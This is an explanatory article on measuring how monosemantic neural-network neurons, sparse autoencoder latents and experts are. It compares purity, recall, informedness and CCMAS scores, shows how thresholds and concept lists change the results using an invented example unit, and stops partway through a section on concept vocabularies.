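# How to score the monosemanticity of neurons, experts and dictionary latents

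## What a monosemanticity score tries to capture

A part of a neural network is monosemantic if it represents one concept and nothing else. This matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, because a person can name a part that has one meaning, watch for it and trace what depends on it. A monosemanticity score measures how close a part comes to this ideal. Researchers have proposed many scores based on different definitions, and the same part can score well on one and badly on another.

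### Neurons, latents and experts

A neural network turns its input into one list of numbers after another. A neuron is a single position in one of these lists, and its activation is the number there for a particular input. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block inside each layer that processes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. A neuron "fires" on an input when its activation is clearly different from zero. The cutoff for "clearly different" is a choice, and it matters a good deal.

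Neurons come with the network. Latents do not: a researcher has to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to get them. An SAE rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wrote the approximation as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

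where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of neuron activations for one token, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is one direction in the dictionary, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the amount of that direction in $\mathbf{x}$. Entry $i$ of this code is a latent and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activation. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the $f_i$, so for any one token most of them are zero. Bricken and colleagues took a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on it, looking for units that would be more monosemantic than the neurons. They call the latents "features", as many others do, which blurs the difference between what a dictionary contains and what the network represents.

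An expert is much bigger than either. Some language models, called mixture-of-experts models, replace the single MLP in a layer with several parallel MLPs, the experts, and a small router sends each token to only some of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model of this type, the experts the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons per layer in total, and one further expert runs on every token. An expert has no single activation in the way a neuron does, and the nearest equivalent is whether the router sends it a token.

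"Unit" is a convenient word for the thing under scoring, whether neuron, latent or expert.

### One neuron, several meanings

The standard example of a unit that fails the ideal is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes how it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization, a method that generates images to maximise a neuron's activation, produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. These have no common element, so they don't support the idea that the neuron detects some visual detail shared by cats and cars.

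A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues found one in their small transformer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret when they connect to each other. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

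The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a concept as it exists inside the network, typically a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular combination of neurons. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. If each feature is present in few inputs, two features with overlapping directions seldom occur together, so the overlap does little damage. As a result, any one neuron takes part in many directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this in tiny trained networks. Making the features rarer shifted the neurons from monosemantic to polysemantic, until each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons and no neuron belonged to only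 one feature.

Superposition and polysemanticity are different, and a score for one does not measure the other. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) calls polysemanticity local, because researchers can establish it by studying one neuron, and superposition global, because they must find more features than neurons to establish it. Neurons can also be polysemantic when there are no more features than neurons. Suppose a network has two features and represents each with its own neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, they stay at right angles, so the network can still tell them apart perfectly, but each neuron's activation now depends on both features. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives rotation as one reason not to treat all neurons with multiple responses as the same phenomenon.

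Researchers disagree about how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from superposition. In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that almost none of it does. On this account, the late layers of InceptionV1 were messy because of flaws in its architecture, and weak tools made them look worse. Cammarata attributes most of the polysemanticity that remains in modern models to neurons that start with one meaning and extend to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition-like compression in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, but not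 in the MLP neurons.

A score does not have to settle this dispute, but it can depend on what one counts as a single concept. Someone who sees only the final state of the "do it yourself" neuron could reasonably count two unrelated concepts, while someone who watched it grow could count one. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but says the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one views as "one thing". Tigges and colleagues likewise hold that the label "monosemantic" can depend on how one counts concepts, though they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

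### A definition for networks with known features

What counts as a concept is not in dispute in a toy network whose inputs the researcher built out of features. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) used such networks. Each input started as a list of 512 features. Each feature was present with probability 1/64, so about eight were present at once, and each present feature had a random strength between 0 and 1. A fixed random projection compressed the 512 numbers into 64, and the network had to recover the original 512 from those.

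To score neuron $i$, they showed the network each feature alone at strength 1 and recorded the neuron's activation. Write $a_{ik}$ for the activation of neuron $i$ on the input that contains only feature $k$, and $a_{ik}^{+}$ for the same number with any negative value replaced by zero. The score is then

$$r_i = \frac{\max_k a_{ik}}{\sum_k a_{ik}^{+} + \delta}$$

The score is the neuron's largest response to any feature, divided by the sum of its positive responses to all of them. The constant $\delta = 10^{-10}$ only prevents division by zero for neurons that never fire. A neuron that responds to a single feature scores almost exactly 1. One that responds equally to two features scores 0.5, and one that responds equally to all 512 scores about 0.002.

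Jermyn and colleagues generally called a neuron monosemantic if $r_i$ was above 0.999, and they state that the exact threshold is arbitrary. It is also strict, because a neuron that responds to its main feature with activation 1 passes only if its responses to the other 511 features total no more than about 0.001. A single stray response of 0.01 lowers the score to 0.990, and the neuron fails. The strictness did limited harm in their networks, because the scores formed a sharp spike at 1 and a large group of neurons would have passed any sensible threshold.

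In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The remaining four had neurons with scores between 0.9 and 0.999, which would have counted as monosemantic under a slightly looser threshold. Networks that differed only in learning rate reached the same error on the task but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. So, at least on this task, one has to examine the neurons to tell how monosemantic a network is, because its performance doesn't show this.

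We can't compute this ratio for a real language model. Its maximum and sum both run over all features, and nobody has a complete list of them. A list of human concepts would be a poor substitute, because some features may have no natural human description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its definition of a concept, which is a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not it has such a description. Even with a complete list, we could not show the model one feature alone at strength 1, because text has many features at once. A sentence from a contract, for example, has a language, a topic, a tone, a grammatical structure and particular words.

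A trained SAE supplies a list of candidate features, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes such a dictionary as an estimate of an unknown representation. Treating an SAE's own directions as the true features and scoring its latents against them would be circular. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to judge whether their SAE was working, but did not find a satisfactory one. They relied instead on manual inspection, reconstruction error, counts of how often latents fire, and toy models whose true features they knew.

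### Three questions behind one word

Even with a perfect list of features, the word "monosemantic" would be ambiguous, because people use it for any of three properties: the unit responds to only one concept, the concept appears only in that unit, or changing the unit changes only that concept. Jermyn and colleagues' ratio measures only the first property.

Published definitions combine the three in different ways. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) requires each neuron to correspond to a single feature and each feature to have its own dimension, so a neuron fails if a second neuron represents the same feature. For Gurnee and colleagues, a monosemantic neuron is one that "activates if and only if a certain feature is present". This rules out neurons that activate without the feature or miss it when it is present, but two identical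 neurons could both satisfy the definition. Barez and colleagues also consider effects, counting a neuron as polysemantic when it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and interventions on those activations influence the model's behaviour for both. A neuron that fires on two concepts but affects the output for only one is not polysemantic by that definition, though it would do badly on any score based only on inputs.

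One latent that Bricken and colleagues studied closely has some of these properties but not others. It responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. When they set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, and the only tokens that the latent had been making less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts share. So the latent responds almost entirely to one concept, and changing it affects little else. But it is not the only latent for Arabic script. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. Several more latents fire on Arabic and related scripts. For DNA sequences, by contrast,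 Bricken and colleagues found only one latent in the same dictionary.

The five toy features with two monosemantic neurons each are a clearer example of the same thing. Jermyn and colleagues found that the two neurons together help the network distinguish a feature that is present from one that only seems to be because of interference from other features, so the second neuron is not redundant.

A concept can also sit in one unit only while that unit is thoroughly polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give a thought experiment with a single neuron that either fires or does not. The data contains four mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, equally common, and each one determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.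 If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training for low loss therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. There is no other neuron, so A appears in this unit only. Yet the unit responds to B as well, and switching it off spoils the predictions for both. (This is another case of polysemanticity without superposition, and Bricken and colleagues take it as a reason to doubt that sparsity alone could make a language model's neurons monosemantic.)

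A unit can have several triggers but only one effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in prompts about two unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". It is polysemantic if judged by the topics that activate it, but has one meaning if judged by what it adds to the output in these two cases. Other neurons could also add "John". An automatically written description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

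The remaining combination would occur if two neurons both fired only on Korean text, and each made both Korean words and closing quotation marks more likely when it fired. Each neuron would respond to one concept, but they would share that concept, and switching either one off would disturb quotation marks as well as Korean. An SAE latent could also have a different problem. Because an SAE is trained on activations without using their effects on the output, Bricken and colleagues note that a latent could in theory reflect a pattern in the data that plays no part in the network's function. Changing such a latent would not affect the output, even if its activations closely matched a concept.

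### An invented unit

Scores are easiest to compare when they are computed on the same data. The following table uses an invented unit and an invented dataset of 10,000 text snippets, each with one topic label and one activation value.

| Activation of the unit | Legal | Medical | Cooking | Other | All snippets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 305 | 300 | 0 | 295 | 900 |
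| 0 | 600 | 700 | 1,000 | 6,700 | 9,000 |
| All snippets | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

The unit fires strongly on 100 snippets, nearly all of them legal. It fires weakly on 900 more, split about equally among legal, medical and other text, and it never fires on cooking. It is inactive on 600 of the 1,000 legal snippets. The table doesn't cover other units or how changing this one affects the network's output, so by itself it is evidence only about whether the unit responds to one concept.

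The ratio of Jermyn and colleagues is defined over features, and the four labels in the table are not features. A legal snippet does not present a legal feature in isolation, and "other" covers whatever the remaining labels left out. If the labels are used in place of features anyway, the result depends on which response is chosen for each label. With the average activation (1.56 for legal, 0.6 for medical, 0 for cooking and about 0.09 for other), the ratio is about 0.69. With the highest activation (10, 2, 0 and 10), it is about 0.45, and legal is tied with other for first place.

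## Purity against labelled concepts, and the effect of the activation threshold

Because the list of features is missing, researchers use labelled concepts that people can recognise, such as the topics in the table, and count how often each one occurs when the unit is active. Purity is the most direct score based on these counts. The invented unit has a purity of 0.95 or 0.40, depending on how strong an activation must be to count.

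### Counting labels

To compute a purity score, one labels a set of tokens, sentences or images, records the unit's activation on each, chooses an activation threshold, and counts the inputs of each label whose activation exceeds it. If the labels belong to whole sentences but the unit has a separate activation for every token, one must first combine the token activations into one number per sentence. Taking the maximum makes long sentences more likely to count as active than short ones, because the unit has more chances to fire. Taking the average can give a sentence a low value even if the unit responds strongly to one token, because the activations on the other tokens may be zero.

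Write $A_t$ for the activating set, meaning the inputs on which the unit's activation is above the threshold $t$, and $C$ for the inputs that carry a given concept. For the concept that is most common in $A_t$,

$$\text{purity}(t) = \frac{|A_t \cap C|}{|A_t|}, \qquad \text{recall}(t) = \frac{|A_t \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Purity is the share of the inputs activating a unit that carry the concept. Recall is the share of the inputs carrying the concept that activate the unit. If the concept is legal text, a unit that fires on only three legal snippets has perfect purity but almost no recall, while a unit that fires on every input has perfect recall.

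Papers use different names for purity, which causes confusion. In signal detection it is called precision, and *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) uses that word for a method that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015. Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and asked people what the images had in common. If 50 of the 60 showed a lamp, the unit scored 0.83, and any unit above 0.75 counted as an object detector. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists the same method under recall. Both names are defensible, because the share is a precision if the unit's activity predicts the concept and a recall if the concept predicts the unit's activity. It is safest to check which set is in the denominator.

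"Specificity" is worse. Bricken and colleagues call a latent specific if the concept is usually present when the latent is on, which is purity. In signal detection, specificity is the share of inputs *without* the concept on which the unit is inactive. Informedness uses the second meaning:

$$\text{informedness}(t) = \text{recall}(t) + \text{specificity}(t) - 1 = \text{recall}(t) - \frac{|A_t \setminus C|}{|\bar{C}|}$$

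where $\bar{C}$ is the set of inputs without the concept. Informedness is therefore the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It equals 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that is active equally often with and without the concept. Gale and colleagues take the highest value over all thresholds and all classes. They also use recall at perfect precision, the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class does, and a looser version that tolerates 5% false alarms.

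Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) has no threshold at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from indices that neuroscientists use for brain cells:

$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_{\neg c}}{\mu_c + \mu_{\neg c}}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the unit's average activation on the class with the highest average, and $\mu_{\neg c}$ is its average on everything else. The score is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if the unit is active for one class only. The score stays in this range only if activations are never negative, as in the networks that Morcos and colleagues tested. In many newer models activations can be negative, and averages of 0.2 and −0.1 would give a score of 3.

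### The scores of the invented unit

For the invented unit, the 100 strongest activations and all activations above zero give these results, with legal as the concept:

| Score | 100 strongest snippets | All 1,000 active snippets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Purity | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.095 | 0.40 |
| Specificity | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Informedness | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Of the 100 strongest snippets, 95 are legal. Recall is only 9.5%, because there are 1,000 legal snippets and 100 snippets can cover at most a tenth of them. In general, if a fraction $q$ of all inputs counts as active and a fraction $p$ carries the concept, recall cannot exceed $q/p$ and purity cannot exceed $p/q$. The limit on recall matters when the threshold is strict enough that $q < p$, and the limit on purity matters when it is loose enough that $q > p$.

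Including the weak activations adds 900 snippets, of which only 305 are legal, so purity drops to 0.40. Recall rises to 0.40, matching purity because the activating set and the set of legal snippets happen to have 1,000 members each. Recall can't usefully go higher, because the unit doesn't activate on the other 600 legal snippets, and no threshold can separate them from the 8,400 non-legal snippets on which it also doesn't activate.

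Real latents have this problem too, and looking at the inputs that activate them does not reveal it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new texts that resembled a latent's activating examples, then checked whether the latent fired on them. Many latents that looked interpretable often failed to fire on these texts, which human raters confirmed did resemble the originals. Average sensitivity also fell as the dictionaries got larger, across seven types of SAE.

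Whether a purity of 0.40 is good depends on how common each label is in the data. Legal text makes up 10% of the snippets, so it is four times as common among the weak and strong activations together as it would be by chance. But a unit that fired at random would have a purity of 0.70, because 70% of snippets are labelled "other", and so would score higher than this one under the literal definition. One therefore has to exclude leftover labels and compare each purity with the concept's share of the dataset.

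Purity also changes if that share changes. Suppose someone duplicates every legal snippet in the dataset. The unit behaves as before, with the same recall and informedness, but its purity over all active snippets rises from 0.40 to 0.57. Purities from datasets with different mixtures can't be compared without correcting for the difference.

Informedness is highest, at 0.33, where purity is lowest. Its formula divides false alarms by the 9,000 non-legal snippets, so the 600 false alarms reduce informedness by only 0.067, even though they are most of the activating set. The gap between the two scores can be much larger for rarer concepts, as it was when Gale and colleagues compared such measures on the image classifier AlexNet. Informedness is a reasonable score for how well a unit separates a concept from everything else, but a poor one for whether the unit represents only that concept.

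Recall at perfect precision is 0 for this unit. Five "other" snippets have the top activation of 10, so no legal snippet has a higher activation than all the "other" snippets. If those five were mislabelled contracts, the score would rise to about 0.10. A single wrong label can reduce this measure to zero, so the looser version, which gives 0.095, is needed unless the labels are very clean.

CCMAS is 0.84, which is surprisingly high for a unit whose active snippets are mostly not legal. The average activation is 1.56 on legal snippets and 0.14 on the rest. The second average is low because the unit is inactive on 8,400 of the 9,000 non-legal snippets. Among active snippets alone, the averages are 3.9 and 2.07, and CCMAS falls to 0.31, so most of the apparent selectivity comes from including snippets on which the unit is inactive.

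Gale and colleagues built artificial examples to show how misleading CCMAS can be. A unit that fires on one image from a class of 100, and on nothing else, gets a CCMAS of 1.0, the same as a unit that fires strongly on all 100. Conversely, a unit with high activations for every class, but slightly higher ones for a single class, scores 0.06 even though the images that activate it most all belong to that class. The cause is the sum in the denominator. Adding 10 to every activation of the invented unit would lower its CCMAS from 0.84 to 0.07, but purity, recall and informedness would stay the same if the threshold also rose by 10.

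The formula's second average is also slightly ambiguous. It can pool all the non-legal snippets, as above, or give equal weight to the means for medical, cooking and other text. Equal weighting gives 0.74, because medical text then counts for a third of the average and the unit is more active on it than on the rest. The two methods agree when all classes are the same size. A high CCMAS for one class does not rule out a high score for another, and this unit scores 0.42 for medical text.

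### Ways to set the threshold

The two thresholds used so far suit a unit with only two activation values above zero. Real units have a continuous range, which researchers divide in several ways. The table shows the results of applying some of these rules to the invented unit, with "legal" as the concept. Where a rule selects only part of a group of equal activations, the figures are based on a random choice within the group.

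| Rule | Snippets counted | Purity | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 strongest, or top 1% | 100 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Top 5% | 500 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Above zero | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Above the unit's mean (0.28) | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Top 20% | 2,000 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Average of the purities at activations 10 and 2 | 1,000 | 0.64 | – |
| All activations, weighted by strength | 1,000 | 0.56 | – |

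Selecting the top $k$ inputs takes little work, gives a person something short to read, and works whatever scale the activations have. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes several methods for language models that start this way, including one in which researchers read the 20 five-word contexts that activate each neuron most. But 20 contexts are a tiny fraction of what a dense neuron (one active on much of the data) responds to. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons look monosemantic in their top examples but are polysemantic at lower activations.

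The same rule fails differently for very sparse latents, by understating their purity. If a latent fires on only 30 snippets, all of them legal, its "top 100" includes 70 snippets on which it doesn't fire. About seven of those would be legal by chance, so a perfectly pure latent would score 0.37. Such sparse latents are plausible. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most, 292 of the 4,096 latents fired on fewer than one token in a million, and another 168 never fired in 100 million tokens.

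Using a quantile of all inputs, such as the top 5%, gives every unit an activating set of the same relative size, but it has the same weakness with sparse units. The top 20% of the invented dataset includes 1,000 snippets on which the unit's activation is zero, and "other" then replaces legal as the most common label. Quantiles computed only over a unit's nonzero activations avoid this, though the number of inputs in each quantile varies from unit to unit.

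Zero is an obvious threshold for an SAE latent, which is off most of the time. For a dense neuron whose activations are spread evenly around zero, it puts half of the dataset into the activating set, and the ceiling $p/q$ then makes purity useless. If the concept occurs in 1% of inputs, the neuron's purity cannot exceed 0.02, even if its strongest activations are all on that concept. The neuron's mean activation is not much better as a threshold, since about half of the inputs lie above it too. For a sparse latent, the mean is usually just above zero, so both thresholds select almost the same inputs, as in the table.

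Even for SAEs, "above zero" can mean different things. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a type that keeps only the 32 strongest latents for each token, so whether a latent is active depends partly on how strongly the others activate. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) used a dictionary of about 131,000 latents with a built-in activation threshold of 1.5846, which removes the weakest responses before scoring.

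A fixed activation threshold doesn't transfer well between models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) counts a latent as active if its highest activation on the test corpus exceeds 0.1 in Pythia-160M and 100 in Apertus-8B, a thousandfold difference that reflects the scales of the two models' activations. Using the same threshold can also make dictionaries hard to compare. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only activations above a threshold and describes a trade-off between the number and quality of the interpretable latents that remain. At a threshold of 15, two older types of SAE yielded just over 1,000 interpretable latents each, and a type that keeps a fixed number of active latents yielded more than 3,000. Some of that gap could come from differences in activation scale, since a threshold of 15 may exclude more of one type's activations than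 another's.

Scoring only sparse units to avoid these problems may discard dense units that are interpretable. *From What to How* (2025) found that, for SAE latents in the image-and-text model CLIP, interpretability correlated positively with how often a latent fired, although its strongest correlation was with the latent's average activation on its top five images.

Sampling across activation bands is now common. *DECODE* (2026) takes examples from a latent's whole activation range, not only the top. Measuring purity separately in each band shows where a unit's meaning changes, which a single score doesn't show. Averaging the bands brings the problem back, though, because the result depends on how one draws them. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and a unit's maximum into 11 intervals of equal width. For the invented unit, only two of these would contain any snippets,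 and their average purity is 0.64. Ten bands with equal numbers of active snippets would give 0.40, because nine of the ten would contain only weak activations.

Dense units also make it hard to find the inputs that any comparison needs, those on which the unit is off. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies latents in a model that predicts protein structure, drew its contrast inputs from proteins that supplied none of a latent's selected examples. The latent still fired somewhere in 5.8% of these inputs, mostly when it was among the densest. One latent had such contamination in 22 of its 24 trials. Its score on the two clean trials would have moved it across the interpretability cutoff, but two trials are hardly enough to decide.

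Weighting by activation removes the need for a sharp cutoff. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) does this for image classifiers by letting each image's label count in proportion to the image's activation. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$, the weighted purity is

$$\frac{\sum_{x \in C} a(x)}{\sum_{x} a(x)}$$

For the invented unit this is $1{,}560/2{,}800 \approx 0.56$. The formula gives one activation of 10 the same weight as five activations of 2, and it isn't obvious that this is right. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) codes latents as on or off, on the grounds that the size of an activation is not yet well understood. When the weighted formula is applied to dense neurons, many small activations can outweigh a few clear ones, and negative values have to be dropped or scored separately.

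A score can also use only the order of the activations. Sajjad and colleagues describe a method that treats activations as predictions of a concept and computes average precision, which is purity averaged over all thresholds, each weighted by the recall it adds. The invented unit scores 0.27, compared with 0.10 for a random ranking. Average precision does not depend on the scale of the activations or on a chosen threshold, but it mixes purity and recall, so a pure unit that covers a small part of its concept will still score low.

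### Top examples that point to the wrong concept

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples can depend on the dataset. They ran the language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. By "neuron" they mean one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final-layer representation of a whole sentence, not an MLP neuron.

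Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset on its own would have suggested a neat but different explanation for the neuron.

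To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers), or ten random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the random-sentence sets. In the neuron sets with a pattern, an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences fitted it. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

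The result for random directions is the most damaging one for scores based on top examples. A random mixture of neurons has no special claim to a meaning, yet its top ten looked just as coherent as a real neuron's. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to the geometry of the model. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences that lie furthest along *any* direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic. Their measure of how far a top ten consisted of such neighbours averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in one have little to do with those in another. (Outliers play a part as well: the 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others accounted for 48% of the top activations, though the illusion persisted without them.)

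Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. Merging them and taking the top ten again is not enough. When they compared the datasets in pairs, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every sentence in one dataset's top ten had a higher activation than every sentence in the other's, so a merged top ten would come entirely from one dataset. One has to look at each dataset separately or use more of the activation range.

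Bolukbasi and colleagues split each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs in a single dataset. They found it for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets at once, which is still far above the chance rate for four datasets together. So some neurons are related to a word in all four datasets, but most relations found in one dataset do not hold in all the others.

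These neurons are dense, and each represents something about an entire sentence, so the numbers may not apply to SAE latents or to neurons that respond to single tokens. The test with random directions would be easy to repeat on those latents and neurons, and random directions are a better baseline for top-example purity than random sentences.

### Weak activations of SAE latents

Sparse latents have a clearer boundary between on and off, but their purity also changes with activation strength. Bricken and colleagues measured this for the Arabic-script latent. They scored each token by the log ratio of the string's probability in Arabic script to its probability in the whole dataset, and used the score to split the latent's activations into Arabic and other text. Arabic script made up 98% of the strong activations but 25% of the tokens on which the latent was barely active.

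Arabic script is so rare in the training data that a purity of 25% among the Arabic latent's weakest activations is still about 190 times the base rate. The invented unit's weak activations have a higher purity, at 34% legal, but that is only 3.4 times the base rate. Raw purity therefore wrongly ranks the invented unit above the Arabic latent, whose weak activations carry much more information about its concept.

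Bricken and colleagues suggest three explanations for the remaining impurity. The labels may be wrong, because spaces, punctuation and line breaks inside Arabic text do not belong to the Arabic character set. Weak activations may reflect the model's uncertainty about whether the text is Arabic. Or the dictionary may be too small, so that features without their own latent weakly activate many other latents. Only the third explanation means that the latent responds to something other than its concept.

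Bricken and colleagues could check the automatic labels directly for the DNA latent. In all but two of the displayed cases where the latent fired weakly and the label disagreed, the text was DNA. The labelling had missed strings such as "TGG AGT" because of the space. Some of the impurity in the lower range is therefore measurement error. Purity also depends on the quality of the latent. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second dictionary on a copy of the model with a different random initialization, its closest match to the Arabic latent was purer in the lowest part of the range.

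These latents were chosen because they are easy to label. For a broader sample, a rater judged 412 activation intervals from 162 units without knowing which units were neurons and which were latents. Strong intervals fit the rater's overall interpretation better than weak ones. Many latents were consistent over their whole activation range, while some were consistent in the top 60% and quickly became harder to interpret below that. Bricken and colleagues accept that there may be some polysemanticity in the low activations. They also point out that a latent would produce this pattern if its direction were slightly off from the true feature.

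Paulo and Belrose examined the question without labels. They trained SAEs on the small language model SmolLM2 and divided each latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength. A judge saw five texts, four from one group and one that did not activate the latent, and had to pick the one that did not. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest group than for the weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest group. For the most interpretable latents, it stayed above 75% in every group.

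In a second test, all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different strength group than the other four. The judge, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, had to pick it out. If a latent stood for one concept that is either present or absent, weak and strong texts would look alike and the judge would have to guess, with a 20% chance of being right. The judge was right 51% of the time when one text from the weakest group was placed among four from the strongest, but only about 13% of the time when a strong text was placed among four weak ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be both monosemantic and binary.

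That leaves open whether the latents mix several concepts or represent one concept by degrees, as a latent for anger might if it responded weakly to irritation. Paulo and Belrose expected that, on a simple scale, a strong text would stand out among weak ones as much as a weak text among strong ones. The difference between the two directions therefore counts somewhat against a simple scale. It fits better with strong texts that closely resemble one another and weak texts so varied that nothing stands out among them. If so, low purity over all active inputs would reflect real mixing in these latents, even though their top examples look clean.

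### How much weak activations matter

The usual reply is that weak activations have little effect on what the model does. Bricken and colleagues make a good case for this in their one-layer transformer, where a latent's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its activation, so an activation of 10 changes the prediction about five times as much as an activation of 2. In deeper models, later layers can amplify or suppress a signal, and Bricken and colleagues say that the argument there rests on conjecture.

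Even in the one-layer case, the argument is about single tokens. Weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones, so their total can be large. For the invented unit, the 900 weak activations add up to 1,800 and the 100 strong ones to 1,000, so the weak ones supply 64% of the total. Whether they matter depends on the shape of the distribution, so one has to check each unit. Bricken and colleagues weighted the Arabic-script latent's activations by their strength and found that most of the total came from Arabic text, so the argument holds for that latent. A more direct test would set only the weak activations to zero and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

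The choice also depends on the purpose of the score. Someone who wants to know what a unit contributes to the output has reason to weight by activation. If the unit is to serve as an alarm, raising the threshold excludes weak activations but misses more cases. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, discusses a latent for errors in computer code that also fires on many non-errors. Shutting down an AI system whenever this latent fired too much would cause too many false alarms, and a higher threshold would let some real errors through. An alarm for legal text built on the invented unit, with a threshold just below 10, would go off wrongly on 5 of the 9,000 non-legal snippets and miss 905 of the 1,000 legal ones.

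## How the concept vocabulary changes the score

Purity depends on the list of concepts as well as on the threshold, because whoever writes the list decides which inputs count as the same concept. The list for the invented unit was legal, medical, cooking and other. If we keep the same snippets and activations but merge legal and medical into "professional text", that label applies to 700 of the 1,000 active snippets, so purity rises from 0.40 to 0.70. If we instead split legal text into contracts and court rulings, and the 100 strongest snippets include 48 contracts and 47 rulings, their purity falls from 0.95 to 0.48.

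### Broad, narrow and missing concepts

Comparing purity with a category's share of the dataset removes part of this effect. The table assumes that half of the 1,000 legal snippets are contracts.

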